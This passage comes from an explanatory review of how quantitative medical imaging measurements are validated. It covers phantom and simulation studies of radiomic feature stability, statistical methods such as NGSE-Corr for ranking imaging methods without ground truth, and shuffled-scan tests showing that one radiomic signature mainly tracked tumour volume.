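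The average density of the ten blocks ranged from −864 to 652 HU, while that of the tumours ranged only from −186 to 35 HU. The rubber block is the most similar to lung tumours, so its variation is a better guide to variation in patients than an average over all the blocks.

### Moving an MRI phantom

Bianchini, Santinha and colleagues (2020), in *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images*, tested how much a small change in position affects MRI texture. Their phantom was a pelvis-shaped container filled with liquid, with four inserts of plastic beads in gel that imitated tumour texture. They scanned the phantom twice without touching it, then took it out of the scanner, put it back and scanned it again. To measure the same places each time, they aligned the images and transferred their original outlines to the new scan.

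The table gives the share of 944 features with an ICC above 0.9. Tesla is the unit for the strength of the scanner's magnet.

| Scanner | Phantom not moved | Phantom taken out and put back |
|---|---|---|
| GE, 1.5 tesla | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Philips, 1.5 tesla | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Philips, 3 tesla | 79.9% | 11.2% |

The phantom itself may have caused much of the fall to 11.2%. For the 3 tesla scanner, the researchers replaced the watery liquid around the inserts with oil to avoid a different image fault. MRI shows fat and oil slightly out of place relative to water, and the shift grows with magnet strength. Bianchini and colleagues saw much larger shifts on this scanner and suggest that the shifts changed when the phantom moved. Patients also have fat in the pelvis, but it does not surround their tumours the way the oil surrounded the inserts. The falls of 7 and 18 percentage points on the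 other two scanners are probably a better guide to the effect of repositioning alone.

Changing the scanner had a greater effect. With settings matched as closely as possible, only 4.6% of the features showed good agreement between the two 1.5-tesla scanners. Of the 944 features, 31 passed every test, and 11 of those describe the shape of the region rather than its texture.

### Simulating the scan

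In a simulation, researchers can know the true texture exactly and change one part of the scan at a time. For *A Stability Atlas for IBSI Radiomics Features Using Synthetic Digital Phantoms*, Yamamoto (2026) wrote a program that matched all 482 agreed values it was tested on for the IBSI digital phantom. Yamamoto then generated 15 artificial textures and altered each one to imitate nine scanning conditions that varied in noise, blur and slice thickness. Across these conditions, the median ICC of 134 features was 0.13, and only one feature exceeded 0.9. A program can therefore calculate features correctly and still give values that depend mostly on the scan.

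For one texture, the contrast was 0.26 without noise and 8.27 with the most noise. Contrast is the average squared difference between neighbouring voxels, and random noise raises it by twice the noise variance because it changes each voxel independently. Yamamoto's figures are consistent with grey levels 25 units wide. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 50 units, or two levels, so it should add 2 × 2², or 8, to the contrast. This predicts a contrast of 8.26, close to the measured 8.27, and means that noise accounts for about 97% of the contrast measured in that image. Blur makes neighbouring voxels more alike, and the strongest blur lowered the contrast to 0.16.

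Researchers can sometimes remove the effect of noise because it is so regular. Yamamoto corrected the contrast to within about 4% of its noise-free value when the amount of noise was known, and to within about 11% when he had to estimate it from the image. The correction would be less reliable in patients, where noise and blur often change together. The low median ICC does not apply directly to hospitals, because Yamamoto deliberately chose harsh conditions and his program altered finished images instead of simulating how X-rays pass through a body.

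More elaborate simulations include the physics of the scanner. *Emerging Frameworks for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers run these virtual imaging trials for positron emission tomography (PET), which measures where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. They begin with digital patients whose anatomy varies as it does in real people, and add tumours of known size and tracer uptake. A second program simulates the radiation leaving the body and the signals it produces in the detectors, including scatter and noise. The researchers construct an image from those signals, run the measurement software on it, and compare the result with the value they put in.

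Simulations allow tests that would be impossible in patients. Researchers can scan the same digital person hundreds of times without exposing anyone to radiation, and can check whether a program's bias is larger for small tumours than for large ones. They can also shrink a digital tumour by 10% and check whether the program reports the full change. Researchers also use simulations to test statistical methods that rank programs without knowing the true values.

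The true value is exact only inside the simulation. If the digital tumours have sharp edges and real ones fade into the surrounding tissue, a program will seem more accurate than it is. Simulations that follow individual particles are more accurate but slower than methods that simplify the physics. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate the simulations too, and see virtual trials as a way to choose promising methods for testing in patients.

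### From phantom to patient

A poor result on a phantom is usually more informative than a good one. If a feature changes when the same block of rubber goes through another scanner, it will probably change in patients under the same conditions, unless the phantom itself caused the change, as the oil may have done. A feature that is stable on a phantom may still vary in patients, because a phantom does not breathe or move. Bianchini and colleagues add that a phantom also lacks a filling bladder, a moving bowel and blood flow.

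Results also depend on the object. *A Narrative Review of Photon-Counting CT and Radiomics in Cardiothoracic Imaging* describes an experiment on images that a CT scanner calculated for different X-ray energies. The choice of energy did not significantly affect 36 of 93 features in apples, 33 in onions and 28 in oranges. In *Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors* (2026), researchers scanned plastic grids and egg-shaped objects ten times on each of several MRI scanners. The egg-shaped objects, which contained vitamin capsules and olive oil, gave less consistent values than the grids. Tumours don't resemble either object, so it is hard to say which result would apply to them.

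Tests on a simple phantom may even suggest the wrong setting to standardise. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the kernel, the scanner's smoothing setting, had the greatest effect on measurements of their blocks. *The discriminative power and stability of radiomics features with CT variations* (2021) notes that slice thickness seems to matter more in studies of real patients, and that phantoms with simple backgrounds do not show this. A hospital that relied on such a phantom might standardise the kernel first and leave slice thickness unchanged.

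Researchers have tried to solve this problem by copying real tissue. Mahmood, Apte and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control of radiomic features using 3D-printed CT phantoms*, printed five tumours from patients' CT scans inside a background copied from a diseased liver. Across 30 repeated scans, the features they tested varied by less than 1%. But co-occurrence contrast changed by more than 40% when they lowered the radiation dose or used a scan that combines two X-ray energies, a change that repeating the standard scan alone would not have revealed.

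The printed liver scored 0.71 for similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical. The two resins had densities of about 65 and 125 HU, so no mixture of them could reproduce fat, which has a density of about −100 HU.

The 2021 liver study used a different technique to make its phantom, printing scans of a patient's abdomen on paper with iodine ink. The researchers scanned the phantom 30 times on one scanner and processed each scan in eight ways. On average, 78 of 86 features differed significantly between the processing methods. Yet 84% of the tests still distinguished types of liver tissue, and the researchers concluded that the differences between tissues were generally larger than those caused by the settings.

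That conclusion is encouraging but rests on very little tissue. The phantom contained one metastasis, one benign growth of blood vessels, two cysts and two areas of normal liver. Thirty scans give 30 measurements of the same metastasis, and features that could distinguish it from those two cysts may not distinguish other patients' metastases from cysts. Both percentages also depend on the number of scans, as the researchers acknowledge, since even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant after enough repeats.

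### Testing trained networks on phantoms

A texture formula works the same way on cork as on a tumour, but a neural network may not, because it has learned from scans of people. A program trained to outline livers has no liver to find in a block of cork, and if it failed on a printed liver, the cause could be the ink or resin. Success on a printed liver would not prove that the program works on patients either, since a phantom presents the same clear anatomy every time. For example, a phantom without a blood clot could not have revealed that Davies and colleagues' program labelled a clot as heart muscle.

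The texture studies above cannot fill this gap. People drew the original outlines in the pelvic, printed-tumour and printed-liver phantoms, so the results do not show how well learned segmentation would work.

Reconstruction, the step that turns the scanner's signals into an image, raises a similar problem. Older software often uses iterative reconstruction, which improves an image through repeated adjustments. Mahmood and colleagues cite research showing that the resulting noise and sharpness around a tumour depend on the texture of the surrounding tissue. A plain plastic block could therefore misrepresent the image quality in a patient, even with software that was not trained on data.

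Newer scanners can use a trained network to reconstruct images. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) cites an abdominal phantom study which reported that learned reconstruction made radiomic features more stable and better at distinguishing tissues. These results favour learned reconstruction, but the greater stability could also come from smoothing away real detail, or from replacing an unfamiliar texture with one common in the training scans. To rule this out, researchers could make the same change of settings in a phantom and in patients and compare the effects. Such direct evidence is still scarce, so good phantom results for a trained network deserve more caution than those for a fixed formula.

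### Phantoms in measurement standards

Phantoms are most useful for checking regularly whether anything about a scanner has changed. The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), set up by the Radiological Society of North America, wrote detailed technical profiles for individual imaging measurements. It also began scanning phantoms to trace differences between machines, according to *Emerging role of quantitative imaging (radiomics) and artificial intelligence in precision oncology*.

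The Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition (QMIC), an independent non-profit launched in November 2025, is extending this work. Carey reports in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that it has more than 300 volunteer experts in 15 committees. They plan to turn the profiles into guidelines that cover every step from a hospital's preparations to the final analysis. The coalition also wants hospitals to scan phantoms routinely and manufacturers to build the recommended settings into their scanners.

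The aim is to state the conditions under which a measurement has a known bias and precision. Suppose a guideline stated that, if a hospital followed its rules, repeated measurements of a tumour's volume would have a within-subject variation of 5%, equivalent to a repeatability coefficient of about 14%. A phantom can test part of that claim. If the phantom's measured volume varied by 6% between scans, the hospital would be unlikely to achieve 5% in patients, who also move and breathe. If it varied by only 1%, the scanner would be stable, but repeated scans of patients would still be needed to establish the 5% figure.

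Setting such standards also requires cooperation from manufacturers. Gudrun Zahlmann, one of the coalition's two presidents, told Carey that manufacturers must disclose and standardise the settings that affect accuracy. Some of these settings are in reconstruction software that the companies keep secret because they regard it as a competitive advantage.

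## Ranking methods when no true value is known

Phantoms and simulated patients have known true values, but a program may perform differently on real patients. If several programs measure the same real patients, researchers can estimate how precise each program is without assuming that any of them is correct. When the programs' errors are unrelated, their results can rise and fall together only because the patients differ. Variation that appears in only one program's results is probably error.

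### How three programs reveal each other's errors

The calculation starts from a simple model:

measured value = slope × true value + offset + error

A perfect program would have a slope of 1, an offset of 0 and no error. A program with a slope of 0.9 and an offset of 0.2 millilitres would measure a hippocampus of 3.0 millilitres as 2.9 on average, because the error is random and averages zero.

Suppose three programs measure the same organ in many patients. The true volumes have a variance of 4, all three slopes are 1, and the errors have variances of 1, 1 and 4. The researchers don't know these values and can only calculate the variance of each program's results and the covariance of each pair of programs. To get a covariance, they multiply each patient's deviations from the two programs' averages, then average the products over all patients.

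The variances come out at 5, 5 and 8, because each is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. All three covariances are 4, because the programs have only the true volumes in common. The error variance of program 1 is then:

variance1 − (cov12 × cov13) / cov23 = 5 − (4 × 4) / 4 = 1

The same formula correctly gives 1 for program 2 and 4 for program 3. It also works if the slopes differ. If program 1 halved every volume, cov12 and cov13 would each fall to 2 and the fraction would fall to 1, the variance of the halved true volumes.

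*Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) derives this formula for wind over the sea, which buoys, satellites and weather models all estimate imperfectly. Three instruments provide six numbers (three variances and three covariances), but the model has seven unknowns: three slopes, three error variances and the variance of the true values. The paper multiplies each slope by the standard deviation of the true values and treats the product as one unknown, which leaves six. As a result, the formula shows how the slopes compare with each other but not whether any of them is 1.

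McColl and colleagues also calculate how strongly each instrument's results correlate with the unknown truth. In the example, the correlation is 0.89 for programs 1 and 2 and 0.71 for program 3. The researchers cite a recommendation of about 500 samples for such estimates, which is more patients than many imaging studies have.

Unlike repeated scans, this approach can find mistakes that a program makes every time. If one program always underestimates the size of unusually shaped hippocampi, and the other programs measure them correctly, the model will count the mistake as error.

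### Regression without truth

The method came into medical imaging through research on the heart's ejection fraction. Ultrasound, MRI and nuclear scans give different values, and none is clearly the standard. Researchers usually plotted a new method's results against those of an accepted one, but such a plot cannot show which method is better. In *Objective Comparison of Quantitative Imaging Modalities*, Hoppin, Kupinski and colleagues (2002) asked whether they could find the line relating measured values to true ones without knowing the true ones. A companion paper, *Estimation in Medical Imaging without a Gold Standard* (Kupinski, Hoppin and colleagues, 2002), called this "regression without the truth".

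Their method looks for the slopes, offsets and error sizes that make the actual measurements most probable. A computer tests each set of candidate values as follows:

1. Assume a distribution for the true values. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has a lower and an upper limit and can be symmetric or lopsided.
2. Take one patient and one possible true value, *t*. Multiply the probability of *t* by the probability of obtaining this patient's measurements if *t* were correct.
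3. Do this for every possible *t* and add up the results. The total no longer depends on knowing the patient's true value.
4. Multiply the totals for all the patients. The result is the likelihood of the candidate values.

The computer then adjusts the candidate values until the likelihood is as high as possible. In symbols, with *m* for one patient's set of measurements:

likelihood = product over all patients of ∫ *p*(*m* | *t*) *p*(*t*) d*t*

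Researchers rank the methods by noise-to-slope ratio, which is each method's error, expressed as a standard deviation, divided by its slope. A lower ratio means better precision. Suppose one program has a slope of 1 and an error of 0.10 millilitres, and another has a slope of 0.5 and an error of 0.06 millilitres. The first is more precise despite its larger error, because the second reports only half of any real difference. Doubling the second program's results to correct them would also double its error to 0.12 millilitres, so its ratio is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the first. Dividing by the slope solves a problem with repeatability, which a program can improve by understating every change.

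Hoppin and colleagues tested the technique on simulated measurements of 100 patients by three methods. It recovered the slopes, offsets and errors well when they assumed the right distribution of true values. When they instead assumed that every ejection fraction from 0 to 100% was equally common, the slopes came out too low, because the assumed distribution was wider than the real one and only lower slopes could reconcile it with the measurements. But all the slopes fell by about the same amount and stayed in the same order, and the error estimates remained accurate. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the individual slopes. They also found that the computer could estimate the shape of the distribution along with the slopes, offsets and errors.

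Knowing the true values still gives better results. Kupinski and colleagues compared their method, regression without truth, with ordinary regression on the true values and found that the gap narrowed as the number of patients increased. When they instead reduced the measurement error to almost zero, ordinary regression became almost perfect, but regression without truth remained somewhat inaccurate.

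### When two programs share an error

Both the formula and the original method assume that the programs' errors are unrelated. This is often wrong, because the programs usually work from the same scan. If the patient moved, the blur may make every program misplace an edge in the same direction. Programs that learned from the same hospital's outlines may also tend to make the same errors.

Suppose programs 1 and 2 still have error variances of 1, but 0.8 of each comes from an error they share. Their covariance rises from 4 to 4.8, and nothing else changes. The formula now gives program 1 an error variance of 5 − (4.8 × 4) / 4, or 0.2.

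| Program | True error variance | Estimate with unrelated errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |

The formula estimates the error variance of programs 1 and 2 at one fifth of its true value because it treats the error they share as a real difference between patients. It also overestimates the error variance of program 3, which does not share that error.

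The ranking is still correct here because program 3 really is the worst. Suppose instead that program 3 is the best, with an error variance of 0.5. The formula would estimate that variance at 1.17, nearly six times as high as the estimates for the other two. A hospital would then reject the best program because it did not make the same mistakes as the others. Adding more patients would not help, since the estimates would converge on the wrong values.

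A fourth program can sometimes expose the problem. If its errors are unrelated to the others', researchers can calculate program 1's error from programs 1, 3 and 4, which gives the correct value of 1. The trio that includes program 2 gives 0.2, and this conflict shows that some errors are related. McColl and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their wind data. When they changed the satellite product used as the third source, the estimated errors of the buoys and the weather model changed by more than chance could explain. They attribute this to small violations of the error model's assumptions or to imperfect corrections for the different areas that the instruments cover.

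### How NGSE-Corr models shared errors

Hoppin and colleagues left correlated errors for future work. *A no-gold-standard technique to objectively evaluate quantitative imaging methods using patient data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the mathematics for including them. *No-gold-standard evaluation of quantitative imaging methods in the presence of correlated noise* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea on 160 sets of simulated measurements. The technique ranked three methods correctly in 83% of the sets and identified the best method in 97%.

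The current version is NGSE-Corr, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *NGSE-Corr*. The name stands for no-gold-standard evaluation with correlated noise. Instead of assuming that the covariance between two methods' errors is zero, it estimates that covariance from the data. For three methods, it has to estimate 16 values:

| What NGSE-Corr estimates | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Slopes | 3 |
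| Offsets | 3 |
| Error variances | 3 |
| Covariances between errors | 3 |
| Shape and limits of the true-value distribution | 4 |

The six variances and covariances of the measurements cannot determine this many unknowns, so the additional information has to come from the shape of the data's distribution. NGSE-Corr assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is symmetric. If the measurements are lopsided, with many low values and a few very high ones, the lopsidedness must come from real differences between patients. The more lopsided a method's results are, the more of their variation reflects those differences.

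This clue disappears if the true values are symmetrically distributed, which probably explains the weakest results. Liu and colleagues ran 800 simulations for each of three distributions, with 200 true values in each simulation.

| Distribution of true values | All three methods ranked correctly | Best method identified |
|---|---|---|
| Most values low | 77% | 96% |
| Symmetric | 53% | 75% |
| Most values high | 81% | 94% |

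Guessing would rank the methods correctly 17% of the time and pick the best one 33% of the time, so NGSE-Corr still got some information from the symmetric data. But if the true values followed an exact bell curve, no number of patients would be enough to separate shared errors from real differences. Many body measurements in healthy people come fairly close to a bell curve, so this could be a common problem.

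Modelling shared errors can make a large difference when the true values are skewed. Liu and colleagues also tested nine levels of shared error, using a distribution in which most true values were low. At the highest level, the errors of methods 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.75. The third column below shows the ratios that the simple covariance formula gives for the same settings when the true variance is used to fix the scale.

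| Method | True noise-to-slope ratio | Covariance formula | Average NGSE-Corr estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The simple formula puts the best method last, while the average NGSE-Corr estimates are in the right order. Across all nine levels, NGSE-Corr ranked the methods correctly in 85% of 1,800 experiments.

The researchers also restricted the computer's search to slopes between 0.75 and 1.25, a lower limit of the true values between 0 and 0.5, and an upper limit between 4.5 and 5. Some such restriction is necessary because the measurements alone cannot determine the scale. Doubling every true value and halving every slope, for example, would leave the predicted measurements unchanged. A wrong limit should do less harm to the ranking than to the scale, since rescaling the true values changes all the noise-to-slope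 ratios by the same factor. It could still distort the ranking if it pushed one method's slope against the edge of the permitted range.

### A trial with virtual patients

Liu and colleagues then tested NGSE-Corr on a more realistic problem. Some men whose prostate cancer has spread to the bones receive radium-223, a radioactive drug that can also damage healthy organs. Doctors can use single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), which detects gamma rays leaving the body, to estimate how much of the drug each organ has taken up. The drug produces so few detectable rays that the measurements are very noisy.

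The researchers simulated 1,054 patients and their scans, then measured the uptake in four parts of the body with three methods. Two methods construct an image first. One corrects only for gamma rays that the body absorbs, and the other also corrects for scattered rays and the detector's blur. The third method, LC-QSPECT, calculates the uptake directly from the detector's signals. To judge NGSE-Corr, the researchers compared its ranking of the three methods with the ranking based on the true uptake.

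In 100 trials with 50 patients each, NGSE-Corr identified the most precise method 95% of the time (95% confidence interval 89 to 98%) and ranked all three methods correctly 91% of the time (84 to 95%). With 200 patients per trial, it was right in every trial. The trials used overlapping samples from the same 1,054 patients, so these intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

Finding the best method was also fairly easy. In settings from this trial that the researchers later reused to test NGSE-Corr's assumptions, the noise-to-slope ratio was about 0.009 for the best method and 0.09 and 0.11 for the other two. Ranking those two correctly was harder. Two AI programs for measuring the hippocampus would rarely differ in precision by a factor of ten.

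The same settings imply that no two methods' errors had a correlation above about 0.13. The trial was therefore a weak test of NGSE-Corr's main innovation, which is accounting for shared errors, and an older version that ignored them might have done almost as well. The evidence that NGSE-Corr can handle strong shared errors comes from the simpler experiments, in which the researchers generated the measurements from the model's own equations.

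NGSE-Corr assumes that the true values have a single-peaked distribution, but it usually ranked the methods correctly even when they did not. The trial combined organs with very different uptake, so the true values formed a low group and a high group. Average uptake was 0.09 kilobecquerels per millilitre in background tissue and 0.23 in bone, but about 1.1 in the small and large intestines. In separate tests, the researchers added a second group of high values to a single-peaked distribution, and NGSE-Corr still ranked the methods correctly more than 90% of the time in most settings. Related true values, such as those from several organs in one patient, also had little effect.

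Curved relationships worsened the ranking more. If a program measures small tumours accurately but increasingly underestimates large ones, a straight line no longer describes its results. NGSE-Corr tolerated a slight curve in one of the three methods, but its ranking got worse as the curve became stronger. NGSE-Corr also assumes that a method's error is the same size at every true value. A program whose error is always 10% of the volume would break this assumption, and a single ratio could not describe its precision.

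### When a flawed reference is worse than none

Researchers who have an imperfect reference, such as an expert's tracing, have to decide whether to use it. In *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods*, Liu and Jha (March 2026) simulated measurements by three methods and a reference equal to the true value plus random error. They ranked the methods once with NGSE-Corr and once by treating the reference as the truth. Using the reference gave better rankings when its error was small, but NGSE-Corr did better once the error was large enough.

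A noisy reference makes all the methods look worse and the differences between them harder to detect. Suppose two programs have true noise-to-slope ratios of 1.00 and 1.41, and the true values and the reference's errors each have a variance of 4. The ratios calculated against this reference would be about 3.46 and 4.00. The better program still has the lower ratio, but the other program's ratio is now only 15% higher instead of 41%, so chance can more easily reverse their order in a small study.

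The simulation favoured NGSE-Corr because the data met all of its assumptions, as Liu and Jha acknowledge. It also favoured comparison with a reference, because the reference was unbiased and its errors were unrelated to those of the methods being ranked. An expert's tracing may share errors with a program that learned from the same expert.

Researchers could still use the expert's tracing by including the expert as one of the methods in NGSE-Corr, which would estimate the expert's error instead of assuming it is zero.

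### Adding phantoms and allowing for two groups

Regression without truth needs many patients because it estimates many values at once. Liu and Jha's *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements* (2026) reduces this need by adding measurements of objects with known values, such as phantoms. The likelihood still adds up the probabilities over all possible true values for patients, but uses the known value for phantoms. The version in the paper assumes unrelated errors, so it estimates 13 values for three methods.

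In simulations, 10 known values and 10 patients were enough to identify the most precise method almost every time. Much of this success may have come from the known values alone, because the best method's noise-to-slope ratio was about half that of the next best. With a gap that large, 10 phantom measurements without patients should be enough to identify the best method roughly 95% of the time.

The extension also assumes that each method has the same slope, offset and error on phantoms as on patients. This is plausible for some physical measurements, such as radioactivity in a large, uniform region, but much less so for a neural network trained on scans of people.

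A different extension, bimodal regression without truth, is for populations that contain two groups, such as people with and without a disease. It replaces the single-peaked distribution with one that can have two peaks. In simulations, it ranked three hypothetical methods correctly in 172 of 200 runs.

The technique's developer also tested it on simulated scans of dopamine transporters, proteins in the brain that become scarcer in Parkinson's disease. These scans have to be corrected for radiation that the head absorbs. The technique correctly ranked a correction based on a CT scan and one from a neural network that doesn't use CT above one that assumes the head absorbs radiation evenly. The technique is closer to what doctors need to separate patients from healthy people, but like the original method, it still assumes that measured values have a straight-line relationship with the true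 values.

### Checking a ranking in real patients

Researchers have already used earlier versions of the technique on real scans. The University of Arizona's *Evaluation of Estimation Accuracy without a Gold Standard* (2016) describes a study of three programs that measured ejection fraction in heart patients. Because the true values were unknown, the researchers developed three consistency checks to tell whether the technique had worked. One of them corrects each program's results with the estimated slope and offset, then compares the spread of the corrected values with the estimated distribution of true values. Estimates that fail any check are unusable. Passing all three makes the estimates more credible but does not prove that they are right.

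*Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply the technique. Researchers first plot the methods' results against each other. If the plot is curved, at least one method does not have a straight-line relationship with the true values. A straight plot is weaker evidence that both relationships are straight, because two methods that underestimate large tumours in the same way would also produce a straight line.

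After estimating the ratios, researchers can test whether the ranking depends on which patients happened to be in the study. They draw a new group of the same size at random from the original patients, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the ratios. They repeat this many times and call one method more precise than another only if its ratio is lower in nearly all the groups.

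Researchers can also estimate in advance whether a study will be large enough. Liu and Jha (2024), in *How accurately can quantitative imaging methods be ranked without ground truth*, calculate an upper bound on how often any such ranking could be correct with a given number of patients. If the bound is low, the study needs more patients or more outside information, because a better algorithm will not help.

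None of these steps replaces a test against reliable true values in patients. Liu, Xia and colleagues note that the validations so far rely on simulations, and the 2026 study of NGSE-Corr also used only virtual patients. Researchers could test the rankings directly for some organs. For example, they could rank several programs on scans of kidneys that surgeons are about to remove, then check the ranking by measuring the removed kidneys.

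### Errors common to every method

Even a successful test of this kind would show only that NGSE-Corr can rank methods by precision. Researchers still could not detect a bias that all the methods share. If three programs all measured the hippocampus as 10% too small, their results would be identical to those of unbiased programs measuring people whose hippocampi were 10% smaller. The only protection is the range of true values that the researchers set in advance, and it would not help if they took that range from earlier studies with the same bias.

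The same is true of random errors that affect every program equally. Suppose the three programs in the example share an error with a variance of 0.8. Every covariance rises to 4.8, and the estimated error variances fall to 0.2, 0.2 and 3.2. Adding a fourth program with the same shared error would not reveal the problem, because every set of three would give consistent estimates.

Abhinav Jha, who leads the research on NGSE-Corr, suggests in WashU's *Technique evaluates reliability of imaging measurements used in medical decision-making* that regulators could use the technique to evaluate new imaging products, including those based on AI. It could help them identify which of several products is most precise in ordinary patients. But the most precise product might also have the largest bias, so regulators would still need phantoms or a trustworthy reference to tell whether the measurements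 were too high or too low.

The model's "true value" is also just whatever the methods have in common. If three programs meant to measure muscle all respond partly to fat within the muscle, the "true value" will be that mixture of muscle and fat. A program that measured only muscle would appear to have the largest error.

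## Does the number measure what its name says?

A program can return nearly the same value on every scan and scanner and still measure something other than the property the value is named for. Psychologists ran into this problem with intelligence tests, whose scores may partly reflect schooling or practice. Construct validity means that a number reflects the property in its name.

A doctor can confirm that a hippocampal volume measures the hippocampus by looking at what the outline encloses. Doctors cannot check a tumour's "heterogeneity" by eye, so researchers need other evidence that a score measures it. In radiomics, researchers have found that at least one well-known score did not measure what its name says.

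### The claim that texture reveals tumour biology

Radiomics assumes that scans contain information about a tumour's biology that radiologists cannot see (Horvat, Papanikolaou and Koh, 2024, *Radiomics Beyond the Hype*). This is plausible because a tumour with dead patches, dense clusters of cells and irregular blood vessels may look more uneven on a CT scan than a uniform one, and may also be more dangerous.

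The best-known early evidence came from Hugo Aerts and colleagues in 2014. *Computational Approaches in Theranostics* describes how they calculated features of brightness, shape and texture from CT scans of people with lung cancer or head and neck cancer. They combined a few of these features into a signature, a single score that predicts survival, and tested it on separate groups of patients. The score was also related to gene activity in the tumours. The researchers interpreted the score as a measure of heterogeneity within the tumour, and they thought it might apply to other cancers because it worked in these two.

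Researchers usually judge such a score by its c-index. They take every pair of patients in which they know who died first, and count how often that patient had the higher score. A c-index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a study follows four patients:

| Patient | Risk score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Died after 8 months |
| B | 6 | Died after 20 months |
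| C | 7 | Died after 30 months |
| D | 2 | Alive at 24 months, no later information |

The researchers cannot compare C with D, because D may have died before or after month 30. The scores rank four of the other five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, because C scored higher than B but lived longer. The c-index is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would not change it.

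### The same prediction without the texture

If a score depends on texture, it should stop working when the texture is removed. Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, tested this on a four-feature signature in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), using lung and head and neck scans from earlier studies. They first tested the signature on patients whose data had not been used to build it, then randomly shuffled the brightness values in the scans and recalculated the features. They also ranked the patients by tumour volume alone.

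| Basis of the prediction | c-index |
|---|---|
| Four features, original scans | 0.64 |
| Features from shuffled scans, head and neck cancer | 0.64 |
| Features from shuffled scans, lung cancer | 0.60 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

Shuffling rearranges the brightness values but leaves the tumour's outline unchanged. The grouped and mixed patches in the earlier example had co-occurrence contrasts of 0.33 and 5.0. After random shuffling, each would have a contrast of about 2.7 on average, so the difference in texture would disappear, though each patch would still contain 16 voxels.

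Many features that supposedly describe brightness or texture depend heavily on the number of voxels in the tumour. Energy, for example, is the sum of the squared brightness values, so a tumour with twice as many equally bright voxels has twice the energy. Grey-level nonuniformity also depends on the number of voxels, though less obviously. To calculate one version of it, a program finds runs, which are rows of neighbouring voxels with the same grey level. It then squares the number of runs at each level, adds up the squares, and divides by the total number of runs. If a tumour has 1,000 runs spread evenly over four levels, the result is 4 × 250² / 1,000, or 250. A tumour with the same texture but eight times the volume has about 8,000 runs, and its nonuniformity is 2,000. Shuffling the voxels changes how many runs each tumour has, but the larger tumour still has more. Dividing by the number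 of runs again would remove most of this dependence and give 0.25 for both tumours.

Three of the four features in the signature that Welch and colleagues studied correlated strongly with tumour volume. Bianchini and colleagues note that these three were the only ones not meant to describe shape. Welch and colleagues concluded that the signature was a surrogate for volume and that brightness and texture did not matter to the prediction.

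The equal c-indices alone would not prove that the features measure size, because two unrelated measurements, such as volume and age, could both have a c-index of 0.64. The shuffled scans are stronger evidence. They contain no meaningful texture, so the features must have predicted survival from something else, and the correlations suggest that it was size.

The signature did predict survival, because people with larger tumours tend to die sooner, but the original explanation failed. The study examined only one signature, so it does not show that texture never matters, and the lower figure for lung cancer means texture could make a small contribution there. The link to gene activity does not establish the original interpretation, since large and small tumours may differ in gene activity whatever their texture.

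A wrong name can do harm even if the prediction is right. Suppose a drug halves a tumour's volume without changing its texture. A "heterogeneity" score that increases with volume will fall, and researchers may conclude that the drug made the tumour more uniform. Doctors who only want the prediction would do better to measure the volume itself, which is simpler and easy to check against the tumour's outline.

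### Testing other signatures in the same way

Welch and colleagues' shuffled scans are a negative control, a test in conditions where a valid method should fail. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests a similar test for programs that look for cancer in microscope images. A program trained only on the empty background of the slides should do badly. If it does well, it has probably learned to recognise something like the laboratory or the scanner, which may be related to the diagnosis because some hospitals see sicker patients.

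*READII*, a software package for calculating radiomic features from CT scans, includes several kinds of shuffling. Each one answers a different question:

| What the program shuffles | What stays the same | What it means if the prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tumour | Size, outline and the tumour's own brightness values | The arrangement of the values was unnecessary |
| The whole scan | Size and outline | The tumour's brightness was unnecessary too |
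| Only the surroundings | The whole tumour | The surroundings were unnecessary |

BHKLab's *Data Sources* lists the scans for a project that builds on this software. They include the lung scans of 422 patients that Aerts and colleagues published, and a collection of scans from 3,346 people with head and neck cancer.

Shuffling results are harder to interpret when the measurement comes from a neural network. A network trained on ordinary scans may fail on shuffled ones because its training included nothing like them, even if it relied only on tumour size in the ordinary scans. A fairer test is to train a second network on shuffled scans and compare the two. A drop in performance also doesn't prove that the original signal was biological. If a hospital uses a lower radiation dose for some of its sickest patients, the extra noise in their scans could predict death, and shuffling would remove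 that pattern too.

Researchers can test for such explanations by trying to make the same prediction from the suspected cause alone. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) did this for liver scarring, training one model only on the volume of the measured region and others only on pixel spacing, which is often wider in scans of larger people. Volume had some predictive value, but the full set of features had considerably more, so this signature passed a test that Welch and colleagues' signature failed.

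*A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) reports a competition between many models. It measures how closely each model's predictions followed tumour volume, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put the patients in exactly the same order. The two models built on radiomic formulas had correlations of 0.79 and 0.85, and two of the three neural networks were above 0.5. The third network, which was the best model that used only images, had a correlation of just 0.22 and predicted survival better than volume did. This is good evidence that scans of these tumours contain useful information besides size, but it does not show what that information is. It could be texture, the tumour's position or something in the surrounding tissue.

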